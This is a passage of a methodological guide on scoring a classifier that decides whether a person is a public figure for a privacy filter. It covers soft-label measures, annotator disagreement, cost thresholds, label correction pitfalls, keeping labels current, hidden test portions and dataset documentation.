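Scoring against one group's standard makes sense when that group has authority over the policy or bears the harm. A soft label records how the votes split but doesn't determine whether to mask the name. A "disputed" class needs a cut-off, such as at least 20% of votes on each side. The votes should come from people applying the policy, because general readers may be split over a councillor whom the policy clearly covers, and referring that case to a human reviewer would waste the reviewer's time.

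### Three soft measures

Three common measures compare a classifier's probability with a soft label. Let p be the share of annotators who chose "public" and q the classifier's probability of "public". For one person:

cross-entropy = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Manhattan distance = |p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)| = 2 × |p − q|

soft accuracy = min(p, q) + min(1 − p, 1 − q)

The tester averages the results over everyone in the test set. For the producer, with q at 0.40, they are:

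| Measure | Soft label 57% | Soft label 38% | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 and 0.67 |
| Manhattan distance (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |

**Cross-entropy** is lowest when q equals p, but it still isn't zero for a disputed person. A tester can therefore improve the average by removing disputed people, and scores from different test sets aren't comparable. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. If one annotator in three says "public" and the classifier gives a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite, so testers usually replace zero with a tiny number. Using 0.001 gives a penalty of 2.3, while using one in a billion gives 6.9. A developer can avoid such penalties by keeping the classifier's probabilities between 1% and 99%, which doesn't improve its judgement of anybody.

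**Manhattan distance** runs from 0 to 2, so it has no infinite penalties. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) used it in place of cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels in a competition on learning from disagreement. But it can reward a classifier that ignores the text. Suppose all annotators agree that 80 people in a test set are private and 20 are public. A classifier that gives everyone a 20% chance of being public, the true overall rate, scores 0.64. One that gives everyone 0% gets a better score, 0.40, although it would label every public figure private. Developers can also train on the measure itself. One team in the competition did so and tied for first place at predicting how annotators would split over irony.

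In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues adapted **soft accuracy** from satellite mapping, where one patch of an image can be part land and part water. They interpret it as the proportion of human judgements that a model predicts correctly. With two labels, it equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so it has the same weakness, and the classifier that calls everyone private gets 0.80 in the example above.

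Kurniawan and colleagues also propose soft macro F1, which gives less credit for always predicting "private". For each label, the tester doubles the total overlap between votes and predictions, then divides by the sum of all votes and predictions. The final score is the average of the results for "public" and "private". The always-private classifier scores only 0.44 because it gets zero for "public". In their comparison of measures, the proposed soft measure correlated best with human preferences, but they describe the correlation as modest.

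A classifier can match annotators' votes closely and still be overconfident or underconfident. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained models to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments. Their method, trained on soft labels, came closest to the annotators' votes. But its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it matches the majority label, was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the best simple model. They recommend reporting both calibration error and closeness to the votes, because adjusting a model's confidence improved one and worsened the other.

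### What majority labels hide

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, November 2026), a study of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, provides the most detailed recent evidence about scoring disputed labels. The researchers collected 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each one. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments and split two to one on the rest. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on part of the data and tested them alongside GPT-5.6 Terra and four Arabic-focused chat models, which they only prompted.

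The trained models and GPT-5.6 Terra made errors on 30–45% of the contested comments, compared with 9–23% of the unanimous ones. When three annotators split two to one, a third of their labels differ from the majority, so on contested comments these systems disagreed with the majority about as often as the annotators did. It would be unfair to count all of these "errors" as failures, because many match one annotator's view.

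But the systems also made different kinds of error. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.80, against 0.77 for the better of the trained models. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, compared with 42–58% for the trained models. The trained models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Of 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave religious advice or told women to dress modestly, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those "not sexist", so disagreement between annotators can't explain those 23 errors.

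Two public-figure classifiers could likewise have similar F1 scores while one mislabels people like the viral teacher as public figures and the other mislabels councillors as private individuals. The exact error rates may not carry over, because judging sexism is a different task and the researchers deliberately included extra comments that seemed likely to be sexist. With three annotators, one changed vote can also make a unanimous comment contested.

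Bazaid and Zubiaga also checked whether training on soft labels helped. It made no clear difference to macro F1, but it reduced the Manhattan distance on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons and increased it on unanimous comments in six. The models had apparently learned to make less extreme predictions overall, which are closer to the annotators' labels when annotators disagree and further from them when they agree. A tester who reported only the average might conclude that the models had learned which comments people disagree about.

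The choice between hard and soft scoring can also change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexist tweets, with six annotators per tweet, in which the team that ranked first on majority labels came between 14th and 16th on soft labels.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

Another approach is to have the system predict each annotator's vote. Its error rate on a case is the share of votes it gets wrong. For the producer, a system that predicts "private" for all 30 annotators gets 17 wrong, or 57%. One that predicts "private" for the lawyers and moderators and "public" for the readers gets seven wrong, or 23%, because it captures differences between the groups that a single label would hide.

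Fifteen teams entered the competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues, and 11 of them attempted this task. One dataset had 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, which 506 people had labelled as ironic or not, with about five votes per exchange. The best system got 28.9% of individual votes wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common label. Only the winning team did significantly better than that baseline.

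The results were much better on a set of 500 sentence pairs where annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for always choosing the most common answer. The same four people labelled that set and explained their labels, and the best systems used those explanations. Asking annotators for reasons could therefore make their votes easier to predict. But the competition used the same annotators for training and testing, so its results don't show how well the systems would predict a new moderator's votes.

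A classifier also can't reliably match annotators' labels more often than the annotators match their own when they label the same items again. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were more consistent and repeated their earlier label for 93.4% of comments on average. An error rate of 20% might therefore be excellent for one group of annotators and poor for another.

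A deployed filter rarely has to predict a particular annotator's labels, so comparing a classifier's labels with each annotator's is more useful for finding out whose standard the classifier resembles. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83–85% of the time with the two annotators who labelled just over half the comments sexist, but only 73% of the time with the one who labelled 35% sexist. A tester could use the same comparison to check whether a classifier's labels are closer to the lawyers' or the readers'.

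### Giving clear mistakes more weight

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep one correct label per case but count some errors more than others. They argue that either answer is defensible when annotators split 6–4, while contradicting a 10–0 vote is a clear failure. For a public-figure test, the weight of a case would be the size of:

ln((votes for "public" + 1) / (votes for "private" + 1))

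The normalized excess cost is the total weight of the cases a classifier got wrong, divided by the total weight of all cases. With 17 votes to 13, the producer's weight is ln(18/14), or 0.25. A plumber whom all 30 annotators call private has a weight of 3.43, so a mistake about the plumber counts nearly 14 times as much.

On 1.8 million online comments labelled for toxicity, a simple model had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that the annotators had disagreed about. The gap was smaller for a model that sorted photographs of wild and cultivated plants, which had an error rate of 11.7% and a normalized excess cost of 10.4%. We therefore can't assume that most of a classifier's errors fall on disputed items. Using the weights in training brought no consistent benefit.

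The measure rewards a classifier for getting clear cases right, but a vote margin doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. The viral teacher could suffer more from a false-public error than the plumber would, because strangers already know her story and might use her address. If annotators disagree about her, the formula would discount that error. The weight also depends on the number of votes. A 40–10 split has a weight of 1.32, while a 4–1 split, which has the same proportions, has a weight of 0.92. A tester who collects extra votes only for borderline people would need to correct for this.

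### The argument over keeping disagreement

Supporters of keeping every annotator's view call their approach perspectivism and defend it partly on grounds of accuracy. Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2024), in *Proceedings of NLPerspectives*, argue that in subjective tasks such as detecting abuse, several points of view may be equally valid, and a unique correct label may not exist. If so, it is inaccurate to treat the majority label as the only correct one.

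Critics of a single ground truth also object on moral grounds that it "can erase minority voices". *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and describes majority voting as discriminatory, because the largest group's judgements override the experience of smaller groups. The resulting accuracy score can hide poor performance for the people who were outvoted. In a public-figure test, these might be people who have had their addresses posted online. They may understand the harm best, but they will be a small minority on almost any panel.

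*The Consensus Trap* also claims that high agreement scores require eliminating dissenting annotators or labels. That is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement, as Röttger and colleagues found in their hate-speech experiment. But testers do eliminate dissenting labels when they drop people from the test set because annotators disagree about them.

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth", because an annotator's honest opinion is evidence about the annotator but not necessarily about the text. Valette also points out that annotation is repetitive, badly paid work, so some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from fatigue. On this view, recording every vote makes unfairness measurable without correcting it. Valette would prefer fewer, more skilled annotators who spend longer on whole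 texts.

The argument that annotators can be sincere and still wrong is persuasive when a label depends on facts, such as whether a woman sits on the town council. It is weaker when annotators know the facts and disagree about what the policy should protect, because there may be no further fact to discover. The complaint about annotators' working conditions is a reason to pay them better and check for tiredness, and a tester can do both while keeping their votes.

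A more practical objection is that the software must eventually publish a name or withhold it. Kang and Mussmann note that soft measures assess whether a model's output matches the distribution of human votes, not whether it makes good decisions. Suppose one classifier gives the producer a 55% chance of being public and another gives him 5%. Against the headcount of 57%, the first has an excellent Manhattan distance of 0.03 and the second a poor one of 1.03. But if the policy follows American law and the cut-off is 50%, the first exposes his divorce and the second correctly protects him.

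A vote share measures how likely a panel member is to choose a label, which can differ from the probability that the label is correct. A randomly chosen member of this panel has a 57% chance of calling the producer public, but the probability that he is public under the policy may be close to zero if all five lawyers have applied it correctly. Conversely, few readers might call an obscure councillor public, although she almost certainly is under the policy.

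Perspectivists can accept this and still keep the votes, which help a tester choose a policy and see who would object to it. But for a filter with a fixed policy, the main score should measure the filter's decisions, with soft measures reported separately.

### From a probability to a decision

Cost thresholds turn a probability into a decision. Suppose a false-public error is ten times as bad as a false-private one, and let P be the probability that the policy makes someone a public figure. Answering "public" has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − P). Answering "private" has an expected cost of P. "Public" is the better answer only when:

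10 × (1 − P) < P, so P > 10/11, or about 0.91

The probability threshold for labelling someone public is the harm of a false-public error divided by the combined harm of a false-public and a false-private error. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. For a filter that cleans town records, a false-private error might be three times as bad as a false-public one because voters would lose track of their officials. The threshold would then be 0.25, and a councillor with a 0.4 probability of being public would stay visible.

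At a threshold of 0.91, the dispute over how to combine the votes on the producer matters much less. The classifier's 40% leads to "private", and so would 57%, 38% or the readers' 75% if someone treated those shares as probabilities. A tester can therefore sometimes skip a long argument about a label by checking whether any plausible answer would change the decision.

No formula can determine how much worse one kind of error is than the other. People who have been exposed and people who depend on the records could help set this ratio, but they may not agree. The tester should therefore report results for several ratios. At two to one the threshold is 0.67, and at 50 to one it is 0.98. If the same classifier scores best at every ratio tested, the exact ratio doesn't affect the choice.

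The threshold also depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. A tester can check this by collecting people whom the classifier puts near 91% and counting how many were adjudicated "public". With 100 such people, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the check could miss a moderate bias. Comparing the probabilities with the annotators' vote shares does not replace this check against adjudicated labels.

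### When to refer a case to a person

Some systems can abstain and pass a case to a reviewer. Suppose a referral carries half the penalty of a false-private error. With the ten-to-one ratio, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to answer "private" when the probability that the person is public is below 0.5, refer the case between 0.5 and 0.95, and answer "public" above 0.95. The producer, at 40%, would still be labelled private without a review. If the penalty for a referral were more than about 0.91 of that for a false-private error, referral would never be the best choice.

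A classifier can avoid all errors by abstaining and referring every case to a reviewer, so the tester has to publish the classifier's coverage (the share of cases it answers) alongside its error rate on those cases. When false-public errors are the worse kind, a filter should mask the name while it waits for a reviewer. If someone needs the document quickly, the tester should count the delay against the filter.

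Whether software can tell which cases need a reviewer is less certain. Kang and Mussmann describe earlier medical research in which researchers trained models to predict where experts would disagree and sent those cases for second opinions. Predicting disagreement directly worked better than relying on a classifier's uncertainty. Bazaid and Zubiaga had less success in their Arabic study. They measured how often a model was more uncertain about a randomly chosen contested comment than about a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple model based on word counts reached 59–60%. The best of their trained models reached 67%, and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 54–62%.

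A classifier's uncertainty shouldn't be the only trigger for a review. A tester could compare this trigger with a simple rule, such as referring anyone who seems to have been in the news only briefly, and keep whichever prevents more of the serious errors for the same number of reviews.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes explicit whose votes count. *Beyond Consensus* describes a method by Gordon and colleagues (2022) that predicts how each annotator would vote, using the text and information about that annotator. The user can then specify who sits on a jury and get that jury's predicted verdict.

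A jury of four lawyers, four moderators and four readers would be expected to cast 4.6 of its 12 votes (38%) for calling the producer public. With two lawyers, two moderators and eight readers, the expected number is 6.8 (57%). These are the same two results as before, but anyone can now see which choice produced them. If lawyers and moderators have equal numbers of seats, the expected majority becomes "public" only when readers hold more than about 55% of the seats. A tester could publish this threshold beside the label, so that a user who disagrees with the chosen jury can see whether a different jury would change it.

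The test set already contains real votes, so the tester can reweight them without predicting any. Predicted jurors are needed only for new texts, and they are less trustworthy. *Beyond Consensus* warns that predictions based on broad demographic groups, or on too few members of a group, may reflect stereotypes. It also notes that most fairness evaluations in this field describe the gaps between groups without defining a fair result. The jury method has the same limit, because it can compute any jury's verdict but can't determine who should be on the jury.

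### A results table

The table below shows how a tester might report results for an invented classifier on 500 people, 100 in each stratum. The two error columns are based on the adjudicated labels. The three "match" columns show how often the classifier's answers matched individual votes from each group, excluding the cases it referred. The cost column counts 10 for a false-public error, 1 for a false-private error and 0.5 for a referral.

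| Stratum | False-public errors | False-private errors | Referred | Match with lawyers | Match with moderators | Match with readers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally known people | None possible | 1 of 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 1.5 |
| People with no public role | 2 of 100 | None possible | 3 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 21.5 |
| Local officials | 3 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 15 | 73% | 76% | 81% | 55.5 |
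| People known only within a trade | 6 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 22 | 72% | 70% | 63% | 85 |
| People briefly in the news | 14 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 28 | 74% | 66% | 61% | 159 |
| All | 25 of 240 | 38 of 260 | 69 | 84% | 83% | 81% | 322.5 |

The classifier answered 431 cases and got 63 wrong, an accuracy of about 85%. Accuracy doesn't show which errors do the most harm. False-public errors are 40% of the mistakes but account for 78% of the weighted harm, and errors about people briefly in the news account for nearly half of all weighted harm. The false-public error rate in that stratum is 14 in 70, or 20%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A developer who has time to fix only one problem should probably start with errors in that stratum.

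For local officials, the classifier agrees with readers more often than with lawyers, but it also hid 18 of the 80 officials who count as public under the policy. If readers also voted to label many of those 18 private, both they and the classifier may be failing to recognise people who hold office. The tester would want to read the 18 cases before treating the 81% as a reason to trust the classifier.

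## Correcting the labels and keeping the test set current

Reading through a classifier's apparent errors will probably turn up some cases where the classifier was right and the label was wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets. Correcting them did not change the ranking of models on the two sets it examined most closely, but small errors matter more when systems have similar scores. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) argue that wrong labels had begun to decide the rankings on a test of identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, where the best models all score near 95%.

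Testers therefore have good reason to correct labels after running a classifier, but they risk letting the classifier's answers determine which labels they check.

### How OpenAI corrected PII-Masking-300k

After mapping the dataset's labels to its own categories, OpenAI read examples that Privacy Filter seemed to have got wrong. In many of them the filter had found personal information that the dataset had not labelled, or had rightly ignored something that the dataset had. OpenAI then took these steps:

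1. A program applied fixed rules to clear mistakes, such as the same text having labels from two categories in one example. It also removed labels from placeholders such as "Unknown". On this cleaned version, the filter's F1, counted by token, was 0.960.
2. GPT-5.4 reviewed each span that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not. It could answer "missing label" or "undecided", and it judged about 10,000 spans to be missing labels.
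3. People checked 100 spans and agreed with the model every time. They agreed with only 85% of its decisions in the reverse check, on spans that only the dataset had marked, so OpenAI left those labels alone.
4. OpenAI excluded the 10,000 spans from the score, and F1 rose to 0.974.

Almost all of the gain came from precision, which rose from 0.940 to 0.968, while recall rose only from 0.980 to 0.981. Nearly half of the tokens that the filter had seemingly masked by mistake were no longer counted as errors.

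OpenAI was cautious in publishing both scores and giving the filter no credit for finding the excluded spans. Changing labels after the reverse check could only have helped the filter. The same procedure raised F1 by just 0.002 on CredData, the collection of computer code, so it doesn't always produce a large gain.

The human check is weaker than it looks because the reviewers marked whether they agreed with a decision the model had already made. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared annotators who saw a proposed label for an object in a photograph with annotators who saw none. Annotators who saw a proposed label were clearly more likely to choose it on some datasets, but the effect was weak or absent on a set of street scenes.

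More seriously, nobody reviewed text that both the dataset and the filter had left unmarked. The filter would have missed any names there, and counting them would lower its recall. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless bases its claim of state-of-the-art performance on the corrected benchmark. The model card gives corrected scores only for Privacy Filter, and a fair comparison with a competitor would need the same review of the text the competitor had flagged.

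### Why checking only the errors raises the score

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a better method to settle the cases where the two disagree, and assume that both are right whenever they agree. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, from the US regulator of medical tests, advises against scoring a test this way and gives an example with 220 patients:

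| How the new test is scored | Cases counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Against the older test | 211 of 220 | 95.9% |
| After settling the nine disagreements | 219 of 220 | 99.5% |
| Against the better method for all patients | 212 of 220 | 96.4% |

The better method agreed with the new test in eight of the nine cases where the two tests disagreed. But both tests were wrong in seven of the 211 cases where they agreed, and reviewing only the disagreements cannot find those errors, so the "corrected" score is further from the truth than the original.

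Reviewing only the disagreements can turn an apparent error into a success but never the reverse, so the score can't fall. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the result. Flipping one for each of the nine disagreements would raise the score to about 98% on average. In a public-figure test, the review would miss cases such as obscure officials whom the annotators and the classifier both call private.

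The same practice can favour one classifier over another. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have wrong labels. Each classifier gives the right answer for 30 of those 50, but both are right on only 15. If the tester reviews the first classifier's apparent errors, 30 labels change and its score rises by three percentage points. The second classifier gains 15 cases and loses 15, so its score stays the same. The 15 people whom only the second classifier got right keep their wrong labels.

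Using several models to choose the cases reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Philippov and colleagues flagged 363 of 4,917 items, each because at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 gave an answer that differed from its label. Three professional lexicographers reviewed these items, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 deleted items. The researchers acknowledge that every change moved a label towards an answer that at least one leading model had given, and that this favours such models. They therefore checked whether models from other developers gained too.

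Models are also unreliable at finding wrong labels. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the label. An automated check of about 1,000 of these questions found that the label was right 65.4% of the time. Models can also miss most of the errors. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an automated method found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels that human reviewers found in a large collection of scanned documents. The method relied on models trained on the labels under review, and those models may have learned the labels' mistakes.

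### A fairer review

It is fairer to also review a random sample of the cases where the classifier and the label agree. The tester mixes these with the disputed cases and gives them all to new annotators, who see the evidence and the policy but not the old label, the classifier's answer or why the case was chosen.

The invented classifier in the results table matched the label on 368 of the 431 cases it answered, for an accuracy of 85%. Suppose new annotators review the 63 disputed labels and overturn 20. If the review stops there, accuracy rises to 90%. Now suppose they also check 120 of the 368 matches and overturn six. That rate suggests about 18 wrong labels among all the matches. The classifier gains 20 cases and loses about 18, so its estimated accuracy is 86%, with a margin of error of about three points from sampling the matches.

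In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked agreements as well as disagreements when they audited a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws. A language model labelled each of the 1,507 tasks twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where its two labels differed. Ding and Wu then sampled 90 of the 1,400 tasks where the labels matched, taking a larger share of the rarer categories. Two people reviewed each sampled task without seeing the model's labels or reports, and their review changed two labels.

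After weighting for the sampling, Ding and Wu estimate the error rate among the 1,400 at 0.85%, or about 12 tasks, but they don't treat this as an upper limit. The largest category had no errors in a sample of 40. A common rule of thumb, dividing three by the sample size, gives a 95% upper limit of 7.5%, so up to 85 of that category's 1,134 labels could still be wrong.

The tester should change a borderline person's label only if a reviewer can name a fact or rule that the first annotators missed. If the first annotators split three to two over the reality-show nurse, a new group might well split two to three, and switching her label would only replace one chance result with another. If the reviewer can't name a missed fact or rule, the tester should add the new votes to the old ones.

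### When a person's status changes

A label can be right when annotators assign it and wrong a year later, because people win elections, retire or go viral. Stating a date in the case partly prevents this, because someone who held a council seat in June 2026 will always have held it then. The label can still be wrong if a tester reuses it for a request made today, or if an assistant searches the web and finds newer facts than the annotators saw.

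Banks face a similar problem because they must make extra checks on customers who hold or recently held important public offices. OpenSanctions, which supplies data for these checks, builds its database around offices instead of labelling people directly, according to its *Politically exposed persons*. Each record links a person to an office with start and end dates. A public-figure test set can store the same facts and apply the labelling policy to them to produce each label, so that a new end date updates every case that depends on it.

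The policy must also set how long public-figure status lasts after someone leaves office. OpenSanctions' *How we represent political office-holders* gives 20 years for national and intergovernmental posts and five years for all others. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Time Limits of PEP Status* (2022) explains that status eventually ends because a former official's influence fades, but continues for a time because a corrupt official may wait until leaving office to spend the money. Under Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021), written for moderating insults, unsuccessful candidates stopped counting as public figures 30 days after the election.

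None of these periods suits every classifier. Twenty years may be reasonable for investigating bribery but is hard to justify for revealing where a retired official lives.

Here is a possible schedule for the four invented people, assuming that annotators labelled them in December 2026 and that the policy asks the European question about a person's role in public life:

| Person | Current label | Label expires | Review sooner if |
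|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Public on his business | December 2028 | He retires or leaves the music industry |
| Teacher | Private | December 2027 | She stands for office or starts campaigning about the incident |
| Councillor | Public on council business | End of her term, May 2028 | She resigns or enters national politics |
| Nurse | Private on the show | December 2028 | She returns to television |

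The intervals are judgement calls. The teacher's is the shortest because a person caught up in one event can either return to obscurity or build a public career on it. When a label expires, the case should be left out of the current score until somebody renews the label. The label shouldn't switch automatically to "private", because the councillor may have won another term. Even if she left office, her council votes would still be public matters, though her next job might not be.

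End dates are often missing. When one is, OpenSanctions assumes that the person still holds the office only if the source reliably lists current office-holders and nobody else. Otherwise it can mark the status "unknown", which is safer than guessing. It also records when an office itself began and ended, according to OpenSanctions' *Using PEP data*. If the councillor's town merged with its neighbour, the date the council closed would show that her seat no longer existed, even if nobody recorded her departure.

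Scheduled reviews will miss some changes, so once a year the tester should look up a random sample of people from each stratum. If many labels in a stratum have changed, the tester should check all of them. If the policy changes, the tester should relabel everyone the new rule could affect. After either kind of update, the tester should release a new numbered version and rerun older classifiers on it before comparing them with newer ones.

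### Memorised cases and a hidden portion

If a test set is public, a model may have trained on it and learned the answers. Philippov and colleagues include in their release a "canary", a unique and improbable string of text. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the file, although a model could also train on a copy without the string.

Corrected labels can also help testers check whether a model has memorised the test set. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests measuring how often the model agrees with labels known to be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove memorisation, since the model may tend to make the same mistakes as the annotators. With only two labels, any mistake on a mislabelled case matches the wrong label, so the tester needs a baseline. If a classifier gets 30% of local officials wrong, it should match about 30% of the wrong labels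 in that group. If it matches 80%, it may have memorised them.

Keeping part of the test set hidden is a more reliable protection. The tester splits each stratum at random, publishes one part so that developers can see what the cases look like, and scores classifiers on both parts. Suppose a classifier gets 90% on 300 published cases and 82% on 200 hidden ones. The margin of error for the difference is about six points, so the eight-point gap is probably not due to chance. The developer may have trained on the published cases or adjusted the classifier until it did well on them.

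Hidden labels can leak through the scores. A developer who changes one answer, resubmits and sees the total rise by one has learned that label. Limiting submissions and reporting rounded scores makes this much slower. The cases can leak too, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers means sending the cases to that company. The tester should get a written agreement that the company won't keep the cases or train on them, and should replace some hidden cases in each version of the test set.

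Outsiders can't check hidden labels themselves, but an independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement could audit a random sample.

### Requests for removal

People in a test set may want to be removed. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a thorough procedure for a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, which Sony AI built to test computer vision for bias. Someone who withdraws consent can expect Sony to act within 30 days. Sony verifies their identity, replaces their images and releases a new version. It keeps a record of everyone who downloads the data so it can email them to ask that they delete the old version. No person's data stays in the set for more than 20 years.

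Everyone in those photographs had agreed to take part and knew whom to contact. The teacher from the viral video would not know she was in a public-figure test set. The tester can keep the names unpublished but publish a contact address and a description of the sources, so that people can ask whether they are listed. The tester should decide in advance how to respond to a senator who asks to be removed because of an unwelcome label.

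Removing people's data from a test set makes old results harder to reproduce. Philippov and colleagues freeze each version of their benchmark so that anyone can repeat an old result, while Hutiri and Hoag say that Sony withdraws old versions. Sony's approach is better for a test set about real people. The tester can delete a person's name and text but keep the totals for each stratum, so that old scores can still be interpreted.

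Removals can also change what the test measures, because borderline people probably have the most reason to ask for removal. Each person removed should be replaced by someone from the same stratum. Removal can't undo publications or software that already used a person's data, as Sony warns its participants.

### What the documentation must state

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test set was made. These are the minimum entries:

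| Entry | What to state | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The full instructions, with their version number | Philippov and colleagues reproduce the reviewers' brief |
| Annotator groups | Who labelled, how many there were, and their training and pay | Hutiri and Hoag report 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers, paid at least their local minimum wage |
| Raw votes | Each annotator's answer before adjudication, with the reason | Philippov and colleagues release every reviewer's choice and rationale |
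| Sampling frame | Where the cases came from and each one's chance of selection | Ding and Wu give the sampling rate for each category in their review |
| Dates | When the texts were written, when annotators labelled them, and what date each label describes | Hutiri and Hoag give the years the photographs span and when collection began |

For hidden cases about private individuals, the tester can publish vote totals for each stratum instead of individual votes. The sampling entry should also account for missing cases. The FDA asks for the number of subjects planned, tested, used in the analysis and left out. Readers could use the same four numbers to see whether a tester had dropped the people annotators disagreed about.

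Every version of the test set also needs a log of corrections that records the old label, the new one, the reason for the change and what prompted the check. If a classifier's answer prompted it, the log should name the classifier. Readers can then count how many corrections raised that classifier's score and see whether anyone looked for corrections that would lower it.
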